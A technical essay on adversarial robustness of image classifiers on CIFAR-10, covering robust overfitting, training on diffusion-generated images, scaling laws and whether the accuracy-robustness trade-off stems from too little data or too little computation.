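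To measure the drop, Raghunathan and colleagues trained pairs of networks, one ordinarily and one adversarially, on all of CIFAR-10 and on subsets as small as one fortieth of it (1,250 images). The adversary could change each colour value by 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps. All networks fit the unaltered training images perfectly, and most of the adversarially trained ones also reached over 98% robust accuracy on the training set. The gap in standard accuracy between the two networks in each pair shrank as the number of training images grew.

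However, the gap did not close. Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolated the trend beyond 50,000 images and concluded that more data should eliminate the trade-off. The trend came from experiments with adversaries at most half as strong as the one behind the 7.9-point loss in the 2019 table.

Tsipras and colleagues had found that the loss of accuracy grew with the number of training images. The two findings may partly describe different ranges of sample size. Raghunathan and colleagues note that with about 100 CIFAR-10 images, the robust network can be slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, so the gap must open before it narrows. The same happens in one of the Gaussian examples of Chen and colleagues. Incomplete training may also help explain the disagreement, since it explained the drop that Tsipras and colleagues reported on MNIST.

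Raghunathan and colleagues trained classifiers on between 120 and 60,000 MNIST images, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training gave a lower standard error than standard training, but the gap shrank with more images as both methods approached the same small error. With all 60,000 images, robust accuracy was 91%.

### Adding unlabelled photographs

Carmon and colleagues tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 in 2019. They added 500,000 unlabelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Their network reached 62.5% robust and 89.7% standard accuracy, compared with 45.8% and 87.3% for the adversarially trained network in the 2019 table. RobustBench reports a robust accuracy of 59.53% for the same network under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

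The comparison with the 2019 table overstates what the photographs contributed, because the two networks also differ in training method. By 2020, networks trained without extra data had 53.4% to 57.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.5% to 86.4% standard accuracy. The network of Carmon and colleagues exceeds these by about 2 to 6 points in robust accuracy and 3 to 5 points in standard accuracy. Both accuracies still improve, but much of the apparent 17-point gain in robustness has other causes.

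### Robust overfitting

One of those causes is training for too long. Additional passes over the data rarely do harm in ordinary training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that they do in adversarial training. At some point, often soon after the training schedule reduces the size of the weight updates, robust accuracy starts to fall on test images while it continues to rise on training images.

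Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured this effect again in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They trained WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, for 400 passes over CIFAR-10. The network did best on held-out images after the 86th pass, when it had 54.57% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.41% standard accuracy. By the end of training, these figures had dropped to 44.89% and 82.18%. A run of 800 passes did no better, with 53.13% robust accuracy at its best point and 44.58% at the end.

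With 50,000 images, extra computation reduces both standard and robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network in the 2019 table appears to have been trained past its best point, since its robust accuracy on the training images is perfect. Most researchers now stop training early, which recovers almost ten percentage points of robust accuracy without new data. Standard accuracy rises by only about two points and remains about ten points below the 94.78% of the ordinary network on RobustBench.

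### Images from a generator

Diffusion models can supply extra images without new photographs. They learn to remove noise from images, and can produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Researchers measure the quality of generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images, and a lower FID is better.

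#### What the generator learned from

Whether generated images add information from outside the original data set depends on the generator's training data. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), which was trained without outside images. Their generators for SVHN and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were also trained without outside images. The user specifies the class of each image to generate, and that class becomes its label. When Wang and colleagues needed one million CIFAR images, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. For larger sets, they kept every generated image.

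Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, is the exception. For this dataset, Wang and colleagues compared a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet with one trained on the full ImageNet.

| Training data for Tiny ImageNet | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| With 1 million images from a generator trained on Tiny ImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
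| With 1 million images from a generator trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The generator with access to more photographs helped far more, so results from such generators do not show what a learner can achieve with the original training set alone.

#### How the number of generated images matters

Wang and colleagues kept the length of training fixed and varied the number of generated images available for CIFAR-10. Every network was a WRN-28-10 and processed 50,000 images in each of 400 rounds. For networks trained with generated data, 15,000 of the images in each round came from the original set and 35,000 from the generated one. The table gives accuracies at the end of training, and also robust accuracy at the best point during training.

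| Generated images | Standard accuracy, end | Robust accuracy, end | Robust accuracy, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.59% | 45.29% | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 85.47% | 48.85% | 55.71% |
| 100,000 | 87.47% | 53.42% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 90.58% | 62.77% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 90.89% | 63.50% | 63.35% |
| 5 million | 90.93% | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 91.15% | 64.51% | 64.53% |

With 500,000 generated images, robust overfitting disappears and both accuracies are far higher. Computation is the same in every row, so the improvement comes from the variety of the images. As the generated set grows, training accuracy falls and test accuracy rises.

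The gains are small beyond 500,000 images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Training time must also limit the gains, because 400 rounds use only 14 million generated images in total, so a network with access to 50 million never trains on most of them.

Extra computation, which was harmful with 50,000 images, raises both robust and standard accuracy when enough different images are available. In a separate series with 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues increased training from 400 to 2,400 rounds. Robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 63.84% to 67.30%, and standard accuracy rose from 91.45% to 92.54%.

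A larger network also helps. With one million generated images and 400 rounds, WRN-70-16 reached 65.54% robust and 91.98% standard accuracy, compared with 63.35% and 91.12% for WRN-28-10. With 50 million generated images and 2,000 rounds, WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% and 93.25%, with all its images derived from CIFAR-10's own training set. The best earlier network on RobustBench that used outside photographs had the same architecture but reached only 66.58% robust and 92.23% standard accuracy.

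Gains were similar on the other two data sets. On SVHN, WRN-28-10's robust accuracy rose from 56.83% without generated images to 64.01% with 50 million, and its standard accuracy rose from 92.87% to 95.56%, though the second model also trained for longer. On CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16's robust accuracy rose from 30.03% in an earlier study without generated images to 42.67% with them, and its standard accuracy rose from 60.86% to 75.22%.

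#### Quality and other settings

Higher-quality generated images also improved both robust and standard accuracy. With five denoising steps, the generator's images had an FID of 35.5, and training on a million of them gave 57.78% robust and 88.92% standard accuracy. With 20 steps, the FID fell to 1.8 and the accuracies rose to 63.35% and 91.12%.

The choice of diffusion model used to generate training images can affect a classifier's accuracy even when people cannot see a difference between the images. Wang and colleagues found images from EDM and from an older diffusion model visually indistinguishable. An earlier group had trained WRN-28-10 on a million images from the older model and reached 60.73% robust and 87.33% standard accuracy. Training with EDM images for the same number of rounds gave 63.96% and 91.43%. Some of the gain in standard accuracy probably comes from better labels, because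 EDM generates images of a requested class, whereas a classifier had to label the older model's images afterwards. When Wang and colleagues used a version of EDM without class requests, standard accuracy fell by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 0.9.

Generated images improve robust accuracy more than the usual ways of varying a training set. With a million generated images available, Wang and colleagues tried cutting out patches, pasting parts of one image into another, and several automatic mixtures of colour changes and rotations. None of these raised robust accuracy above the 63.35% that simple shifts and mirror images gave.

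Standard and robust accuracy still trade off when the data set is fixed. TRADES, the training method used in these experiments, has a weight $\beta$ that sets the emphasis on robustness. With a million generated images, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35% and lowered standard accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12%. Raising it to 8 lowered standard accuracy to 90.25% and robust accuracy to 63.19%, though this drop in robust accuracy is about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

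### Scaling data, network size and computation

Wang and colleagues usually changed one setting at a time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) varied network size, the number of images and image quality together, and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict the combined effect. Researchers had already used scaling laws to plan the training of language models.

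They trained eight wide residual networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Networks saw almost every image only once, so that a larger data set always meant new images. The main formula for the test loss $L$, which combines standard and robust performance, is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

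where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $A$, $a$ and $b$ are constants, while $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images. $E$ is the loss that remains however large the network and the data set become. The fitted formula also predicted the loss well on two generator settings that had played no part in the fit.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every image needs its own attack. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this in forward passes, where one pass is the computation needed to classify one image once. Ordinary training takes about 3 passes per image. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about 27, 21 to create the altered image and 6 to update the network.

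According to the formula, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget increases, provided the images are good. For the worst images, a separate fit implies that most of the extra computation should go into a larger network. Wang and colleagues used a network that was too large for their computing budget. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size, with 79 million parameters, that reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.11% standard accuracy.

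Their best network, WRN-94-16, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% standard accuracy. It was trained on 500 million generated examples, drawn from 300 million distinct images, with one original CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Another network, trained without any original images, still reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% standard accuracy, so the generators had evidently preserved almost everything the classifier needed from the originals.

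We can be less certain that the best network learned from CIFAR-10 alone. One of its three generators uses the method of *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models* (2022), which guides EDM with a second network that classifies images as real or generated. This second network contains a frozen classifier from earlier work, and that classifier may have been trained on other photographs. The 70.69% result of Wang and colleagues is therefore better evidence of what the original training set contains.

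#### The predicted ceiling

According to the scaling laws, robust accuracy rises slowly and levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

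Better images would help about as much as more computation. With $10^{25}$ operations and images of FID 1.76, the main formula predicts a loss of 0.61, which is 0.05 above the minimum for images of that quality. Perfect images would lower the loss by 0.08 with the same number of operations. A second formula predicts that all further increases in scale would lower the loss by 0.08, and perfect images would lower it by 0.07.

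These predictions go far beyond the data. The estimate for human performance assumes that a curve fitted to one family of networks still holds when computation increases about a billionfold, and that the training method stays the same, although a better one could change the constants. The prediction of slow progress over the next few tenfold increases in computation is more reliable than the ceiling.

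### How well people do on the same images

To test the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. Three members of the research team labelled the altered images and then the originals. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 also labelled the altered images, and its accuracy would be 85.31% on the same assumption.

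A human accuracy of 90.46% overall corresponds to about 64% on the 2,629 images alone, which was 25% below the same people's accuracy on the originals. The attack therefore does not account for all of their errors. They would have mislabelled about one in eight of these pictures without it, which is understandable because CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers recognised the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. This made 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most labellers chose the same wrong class, and the picture often clearly showed an object of that class. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%.

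The 727 images are 7.3% of the test set, or about one in fourteen. A population conflict would need to affect one in thirteen to account for the whole 7.9-point loss in the 2019 table, so that requirement is more plausible than the faintness of the changes suggests. However, only about 280 of the images clearly show a different class, and an image without a clear object may still have the same most probable label. The attack was designed to fool a network, though, and one aimed at people might find more such images.

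For the same reason, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, the 90.46% figure measures how often the correct class remained visible after an attack on their network, not how well people would do if someone attacked them directly. The study had only three human participants, all from the research team. The figure's agreement with the predicted ceiling of about 90% is suggestive, but the two measure different things and may agree partly by chance.

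### Current scores

The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The networks differ in size, training method and data, so the differences between rows are not due to the added images alone.

| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | None, with early stopping | 85.34% | 53.42% |
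| 2021 | 100 million from an older diffusion model | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | 50 million from EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million from three generators | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top score on the RobustBench table rose by about 14 points between 2019 and 2024, then stayed the same for two years. In April 2026, the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues still led the table. This fits the prediction that further gains from scale alone would be slow and require a lot of computation.

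How much standard accuracy a robust network still loses depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. The leading robust network is 1.1 points below the ordinary network on RobustBench. But it is about 6 points below the best ordinary classifiers, which are close to 100% on CIFAR-10 and some of which were trained on much larger collections of photographs. A fair test would compare the leader with an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same 300 million images. Bunzel's average gap of almost 8 points includes many older robust networks trained on far less data, so it does not establish how much accuracy is still lost.

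Training against a weaker adversary lowers standard accuracy less. Wang and colleagues also trained WRN-70-16 against changes with a total Euclidean length of up to 128/255, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Changing every colour value by 8 steps gives a length more than three times as great. With 50 million generated images, this network had 84.86% robust accuracy and 95.54% standard accuracy. The ordinary network had a lower standard accuracy of 94.78%, but it was a different size and was trained without the extra images.

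Each of these scores applies only to the set of perturbations used to measure it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an attack that shifts hue and saturation but preserves brightness. The attack can reduce the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, and a network with high robust accuracy against small changes to each colour value may still be vulnerable to it.

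#### Newer uses of diffusion models and computation

Diffusion models can help train robust classifiers in ways beyond supplying more images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations of images, which are themselves partly robust. During adversarial training, the classifier learns to match these representations as well as predict labels. This consistently improved adversarial training across several data sets and settings.

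Another approach uses extra computation when the model answers instead of when it trains. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that process both images and text. The benefit depended strongly on how closely the contents of the attacked images resembled the training data. In one experiment, a model whose image encoder had received only light adversarial training gained little from extra computation. But less robust models did benefit when the attacked images were close enough to their training data.

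## How to tell a shortage of data from a shortage of computation

On CIFAR-10, extra images, better generated images and longer training on varied images have all raised both standard and robust accuracy. These gains do not show what caused the original losses in accuracy. When more images improve a network, the original images may have contained too little information, or training may have lacked the computing time or the method to use the information they contained. Researchers have six ways to distinguish between these explanations, but each can give misleading results.

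### Checking whether perturbations change the best prediction

If no allowed perturbation changes the most probable label, the Bayes classifier maximizes both standard and robust accuracy, so the two goals cannot conflict at the population level. For an artificial distribution such as the staircase, a short calculation shows whether this condition holds.

Perturbations that change the most probable label make a conflict between robustness and accuracy possible, but they do not prove that there is one. For example, with two equally common Gaussian classes of equal variance, an adversary can push points near the midpoint across the boundary, yet the same classifier is best for both robustness and accuracy.

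Nobody can compute the most probable label for a photograph. Distances between sampled images are a poor substitute. Human judgement is better, but people miss any pattern too faint for them to see.

### Checking whether the model fits the training set robustly

Raghunathan and colleagues infer from the 100% robust training accuracy in the 2019 table that the network is expressive enough. They then consider two explanations for its errors on new images: the statistical properties of the robust objective, and the way optimisation proceeds on neural networks. Optimisation could still be the problem even though training reached its goal.

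A classifier that reaches 100% robust training accuracy against PGD may still be limited by computation rather than data. PGD may have missed the worst perturbations, so the true figure may be below 100%. More importantly, many different classifiers can fit the same training set robustly, and training may not have found one that is also robust on new data. Two artificial tasks, one limited by data and the other by computation, illustrate this.

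In the 10,000-dimensional example of the Gaussian model, a learner that averages its training data but has only one training point gives that point a score of about 260,000. The adversary can reduce this score by only about 10,000, so robust accuracy on the training set is 100%. Robust accuracy on new inputs is only 47%, and more data would raise it.

Degwekar and colleagues build the other task from a pseudorandom function and an error-correcting code. A learner can memorise its examples and give each new input the label of the most similar one. The code keeps different strings far apart, so an adversary who changes an eighth of the bits cannot make a training input more similar to another example than to its original. This learner is also perfectly robust on its training set, but it does no better than chance on fresh inputs under attack.

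Here there is enough data. Suppose the secret key has 128 bits and each wrong key predicts a given example correctly half the time. The chance that any of the $2^{128}$ wrong keys fits 140 examples is at most about one in 4,000, so a learner that could try every key would almost certainly find the right one. But a fast learner does no better than random guessing, even with a billion examples.

A model can reach perfect robust accuracy on the training set whether the only shortage is of data or of computation. A low score is more informative, because it suggests that training was incomplete or that the model class is too simple. Adversarial training is particularly at risk of being incomplete. In MNIST experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, the starting weights greatly affected adversarial training but hardly affected ordinary training.

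### Varying the sample size with exact optimisation

In the staircase problem, where training is exact, the gap between the two methods closes as the number of examples grows. Raghunathan and colleagues call this a fundamental statistical explanation for why adversarial training needs more samples.

The explanation applies to one procedure, since a learner that rounds its inputs needs only two examples if there is no noise. Varying the sample size for one learner supports the claim that adversarial training needs more data, but not the claim that every learner does.

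A shortage of computation may still cause the trade-off even when a learner solves its optimisation problem exactly. Designers often choose a convex problem because the problem they would rather solve takes too long. Extra data may then make up for using the easier problem.

#### The computational-statistical gap

A computational-statistical gap is a range of sample sizes in which the data contain enough information to solve a task, but no known efficient algorithm can solve it. A standard example is sparse principal component analysis. The data are $n$ random points in $d$ dimensions, drawn from Gaussian noise except along one hidden direction, where the variance is $1+\theta$ instead of 1. The learner has to detect this direction, which involves only $k$ of the $d$ coordinates.

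Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, give the signal strengths at which this becomes possible. Solved for the number of examples, and without constants, they are

$$n\approx\frac{k\log d}{\theta^2}\ \text{ with unlimited time},\qquad n\approx\frac{k^2}{\theta^2}\ \text{ for the best known fast algorithms}.$$

The second formula applies when $k$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. With a million dimensions, $k=100$ and $\theta=0.2$, the two formulas give about 35,000 and 250,000.

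A fast learner can estimate the covariance of every pair of coordinates. Two coordinates that contribute to the hidden direction have a covariance of magnitude about $\theta/k=0.002$, and the estimates have random errors of about $1/\sqrt n$, which shrink to that size at about 250,000 examples. A slow learner can instead search all of the roughly $10^{442}$ sets of 100 coordinates for one with unusually high variance in some direction, which combines the weak evidence from thousands of pairs.

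Nobody has proved that fast algorithms must fail between these two sample sizes. The main evidence that they do comes from the planted clique problem. It starts with a random network of $n$ points, in which each pair is linked with probability one half. Someone then picks $k$ points and links all of them to each other, and the task is to find these $k$ points. Wein (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that an exhaustive search works once $k$ exceeds about $2\log_2 n$, while known fast algorithms need $k$ to be of order $\sqrt n$. For a million points, these thresholds are about 40 and 1,000.

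Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, showed that a better fast method for a version of sparse principal component analysis would also solve planted clique problems that researchers believe to be hard. Brennan and Bresler strengthened this result by showing that, when $k$ is very small, even a mild improvement would imply that fast algorithms can find cliques smaller than any fixed power of $n$. Wein adds that all algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, such as counting triangles, provably fail on cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$, but he warns against being too confident that no fast algorithm exists.

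Brennan and Bresler also cite lower bounds for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of convex programs, on variants of the problem. A computer can solve such a program accurately and still miss a signal that a slower search would find.

#### Gaps in classification

*More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) reports a similar gap in ordinary classification. Each input has $n$ features, at most three of them non-zero, as when a search query contains three words from a large vocabulary. The learner must come within $\alpha$ of the error of the best linear classifier, and the labels may contain arbitrary noise. About $n/\alpha^2$ examples are enough with unlimited computing time, but the paper's fast algorithm needs about $n^2/\alpha^2$. For $n=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.1$, that is 100,000 examples compared with 100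 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

With more data, about $n^3/\alpha^2$ examples, a learner can avoid difficult computation by storing the majority label for each possible input. Daniely and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can succeed with order $n/\alpha^2$ examples if it is hard to certify that certain random logic puzzles have no solution. If inputs have at most two non-zero features instead of three, the gap between the data needed with and without a limit on computation almost disappears, so a small change to a task can determine whether this gap exists.

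The construction in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* shows more clearly how data can replace computation. Each task hides the solution to one logic puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no unknowns. An input consists of the puzzle and a position number, and its label is the bit at that position in an error-correcting encoding of the solution. A single example contains the puzzle, so a learner with unlimited time can solve it and work out every label. A fast learner cannot solve the puzzle, but after on the order of $n$ examples it has seen most of the encoded solution and can recover the rest. If such puzzles take exponential time to solve, then for some constant $c$ every learner with fewer than $cn$ examples needs exponential time.

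This becomes a robust-learning task if each input gets an extra coordinate that shows the label and the adversary can flip that coordinate. With few examples, a fast learner can either rely on the coordinate and be accurate but not robust, or ignore it and make mistakes even on unaltered inputs. With enough examples, it no longer needs the coordinate, and the trade-off disappears. An experimenter who plotted the accuracy lost to robustness against sample size would see it fall to zero and might blame a shortage of data, even though a single example contains all the information needed.

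A trade-off that shrinks with more data therefore does not by itself prove a statistical cause. The table compares three situations in which a good robust classifier exists.

| Situation | Slow learner, few examples | Fast learner, few examples | Fast learner, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little information | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Computational-statistical gap | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
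| Computationally intractable | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

Experiments with fast learners cannot distinguish a lack of information from a computational-statistical gap. The hidden-subspace task of Bubeck and colleagues belongs in the last row, at least for SQ algorithms, because polynomially more data does not help these algorithms. Someone who saw that more data didn't help on this task might wrongly conclude that accuracy and robustness conflict in the population.

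### Varying the computation with the data fixed

If extra computation on the same data raises robust accuracy, the data contained more usable information than the original learner extracted. If accuracy does not rise, that is much weaker evidence that the data are the limit. Longer training on the original CIFAR-10 images did not raise robust accuracy, but this tested only more of the same computation. In the sparse principal component example, a computer a million times faster could still search only a tiny fraction of the $10^{442}$ sets, so accuracy could stay the same for every feasible amount of computation even though computation was the only obstacle.

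A vote among adversarially trained networks may be more robust than a single network trained with the same budget. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* leaves this question open. If the vote did prove more robust, that would be evidence that the single network fails to use some of the information in its training set.

#### What generated images can show

Images from a generator trained only on the original data provide a test of this kind. Let $T$ be the unknown distribution of photographs, $S$ the training set and $G$ the generated images. The generator computes $G$ from $S$ and from random numbers that have nothing to do with $T$, so

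$$I(T;\,S,G)=I(T;\,S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The generated images contain no information about photographs that was not already in the training set or in the generator's built-in assumptions.

The generator and the classifier together are one large learner that starts from 50,000 images. Wang and colleagues used generated images to raise both standard and robust accuracy without extra computation for the classifier, though training the generator and producing the images took extra. The original images were therefore sufficient for the higher accuracies, given the generator's assumptions, and the lower accuracies without generated images were due to the learner rather than a shortage of data.

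The strongest objection is that people who knew a great deal about photographs designed the generator, so its structure may supply knowledge that the classifier lacked. The gain would then come from better prior knowledge rather than more computation.

This effect can be large in the Gaussian model. Suppose a learner has one example in the 10,000-dimensional case, where every coordinate of the true mean is 1. A generator that takes the signed example as the class mean can produce a million new points, but averaging them only returns that example, and the robust error stays at 53%. A generator that assumes all coordinates of the mean are equal has only one number to estimate, with a typical error of 0.05. Averaging its points gives nearly equal weights, and the robust error falls below 0.001%. Neither generator has extra data or does much extra computation, so the improvement comes entirely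 from the second generator's assumption that the coordinates are equal, which is true in this case.

I find this objection convincing against the claim that generated images prove a shortage of computation. But it is still false that 50,000 images contain too little information for any learner to do better than the earlier networks, because a learner with suitable assumptions did better without any more photographs.

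If generated images do not help, we can conclude little about whether data or computation is lacking. Even an excellent generator may not remove a computational obstacle. In the parity task of Degwekar and colleagues, for example, efficient learners can generate unlimited new labelled examples but, under the hardness assumption, still do no better than chance under attack.

#### How real unlabelled photographs differ

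Real unlabelled photographs contain new information about the distribution of inputs, even though their labels come from a model trained on the original data. In the staircase example, unlabelled inputs supply the rare stairs missing from a small training set. A generator fitted to that set can add those stairs only by assuming that the staircase continues.

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the trade-off on CIFAR-10 to insufficient samples, citing the shrinking gap there and the success of robust self-training. Both observations are consistent with a lack of information, but also with a learner that uses its samples poorly. Self-training with half a million real photographs cannot distinguish these explanations because it changes both the data and the procedure. Generated images have since produced even higher accuracies, which suggests that some of the benefit of the photographs came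 from better use of information already in the training set, although training methods also improved in the meantime.

### Proving a lower bound for all learners

Only a theorem that covers every learner, however slow, is conclusive evidence of a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues prove such a theorem for the Gaussian model.

Lower bounds for restricted learners look similar, but learners without the restriction may avoid them. For example, a majority vote avoids the bound for proper learners on the class of VC dimension one, and rounding avoids the bound for linear rules in the Bernoulli model.

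Even a bound for all learners depends on what the learner knows in advance, as the generator that assumes equal coordinates shows. To apply such a theorem to photographs, researchers would have to show that the learner starts out knowing no more about photographs than the theorem assumes.

### Finding a slow learner that succeeds

To show that a shortage of computation, not data, is the obstacle, researchers can start by finding a learner that succeeds with few examples but takes too long to run. Bubeck and colleagues use robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) on a list of candidate classifiers. Its success proves that the data are sufficient. They must also prove that fast learners fail, and such proofs cover only restricted learners or depend on unproven assumptions.

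The slow learner may also require more prior knowledge than is available in practice. It starts with a list that includes a robust classifier for every distribution it might face, and nobody has such a list for photographs that is short enough to give a useful sample size.

Applying this method to a single data set raises a deeper difficulty. Wein notes that if the location of a planted clique were fixed, a trivial algorithm could have the answer written into it. CIFAR-10 is a fixed task in this sense. If a good robust classifier for it exists, some program contains that classifier and needs no images or training time. Questions about how much data or computation a task needs make sense only for a family of tasks that the learner might face, and researchers have not agreed on such a family for photographs.

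### The tests applied to five cases

The staircase concerns the drop in standard accuracy (puzzle B). The Gaussian model and the class of VC dimension one concern why robust accuracy is hard to obtain (puzzle A). CIFAR-10 and the cryptographic task that uses a pseudorandom function involve both puzzles.

| Test | Staircase | Gaussian model | Class of VC dimension one | Cryptographic task | CIFAR-10 |
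|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do perturbations change the best prediction? | No | Almost never | No | No | Perhaps for a few per cent of images |
| Can a learner fit the training set robustly? | Yes, without noise | Yes | Yes | Yes, by memorising | Yes, against PGD |
| Does more data help the usual learner? | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | No | Yes |
| Does more computation help with the data fixed? | No, training is already exact | Not beyond the lower bound | Yes, by voting | Yes, but it takes exponential time | Yes, with a generator |
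| Does every learner need extra data for robustness? | No | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| Can some learner succeed where the usual one fails? | Yes, by rounding | Only slightly sooner | Yes, by voting | Yes, by trying every key | Partly |
| Main cause | A learner that prefers smooth curves | Too little data | A learner confined to the class | Too little computation | Not settled |

More data help on both the staircase and the Gaussian model, but the Gaussian model is the only one where every learner needs them. On the class of VC dimension one and on the cryptographic task, more data may not help the usual learner, even though robustness and accuracy do not conflict at the population level in either task. A single vote that takes little computation is enough to solve the task with VC dimension one, while the cryptographic task would take an exponential search.

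The CIFAR-10 column resembles the staircase in its response to data, but on CIFAR-10 training is not exact and nobody knows the best possible accuracies. The gains from generated images show that the choice of learner accounted for part of both puzzles in the older networks, but not how much of the remaining loss a better learner could remove with the same 50,000 images.
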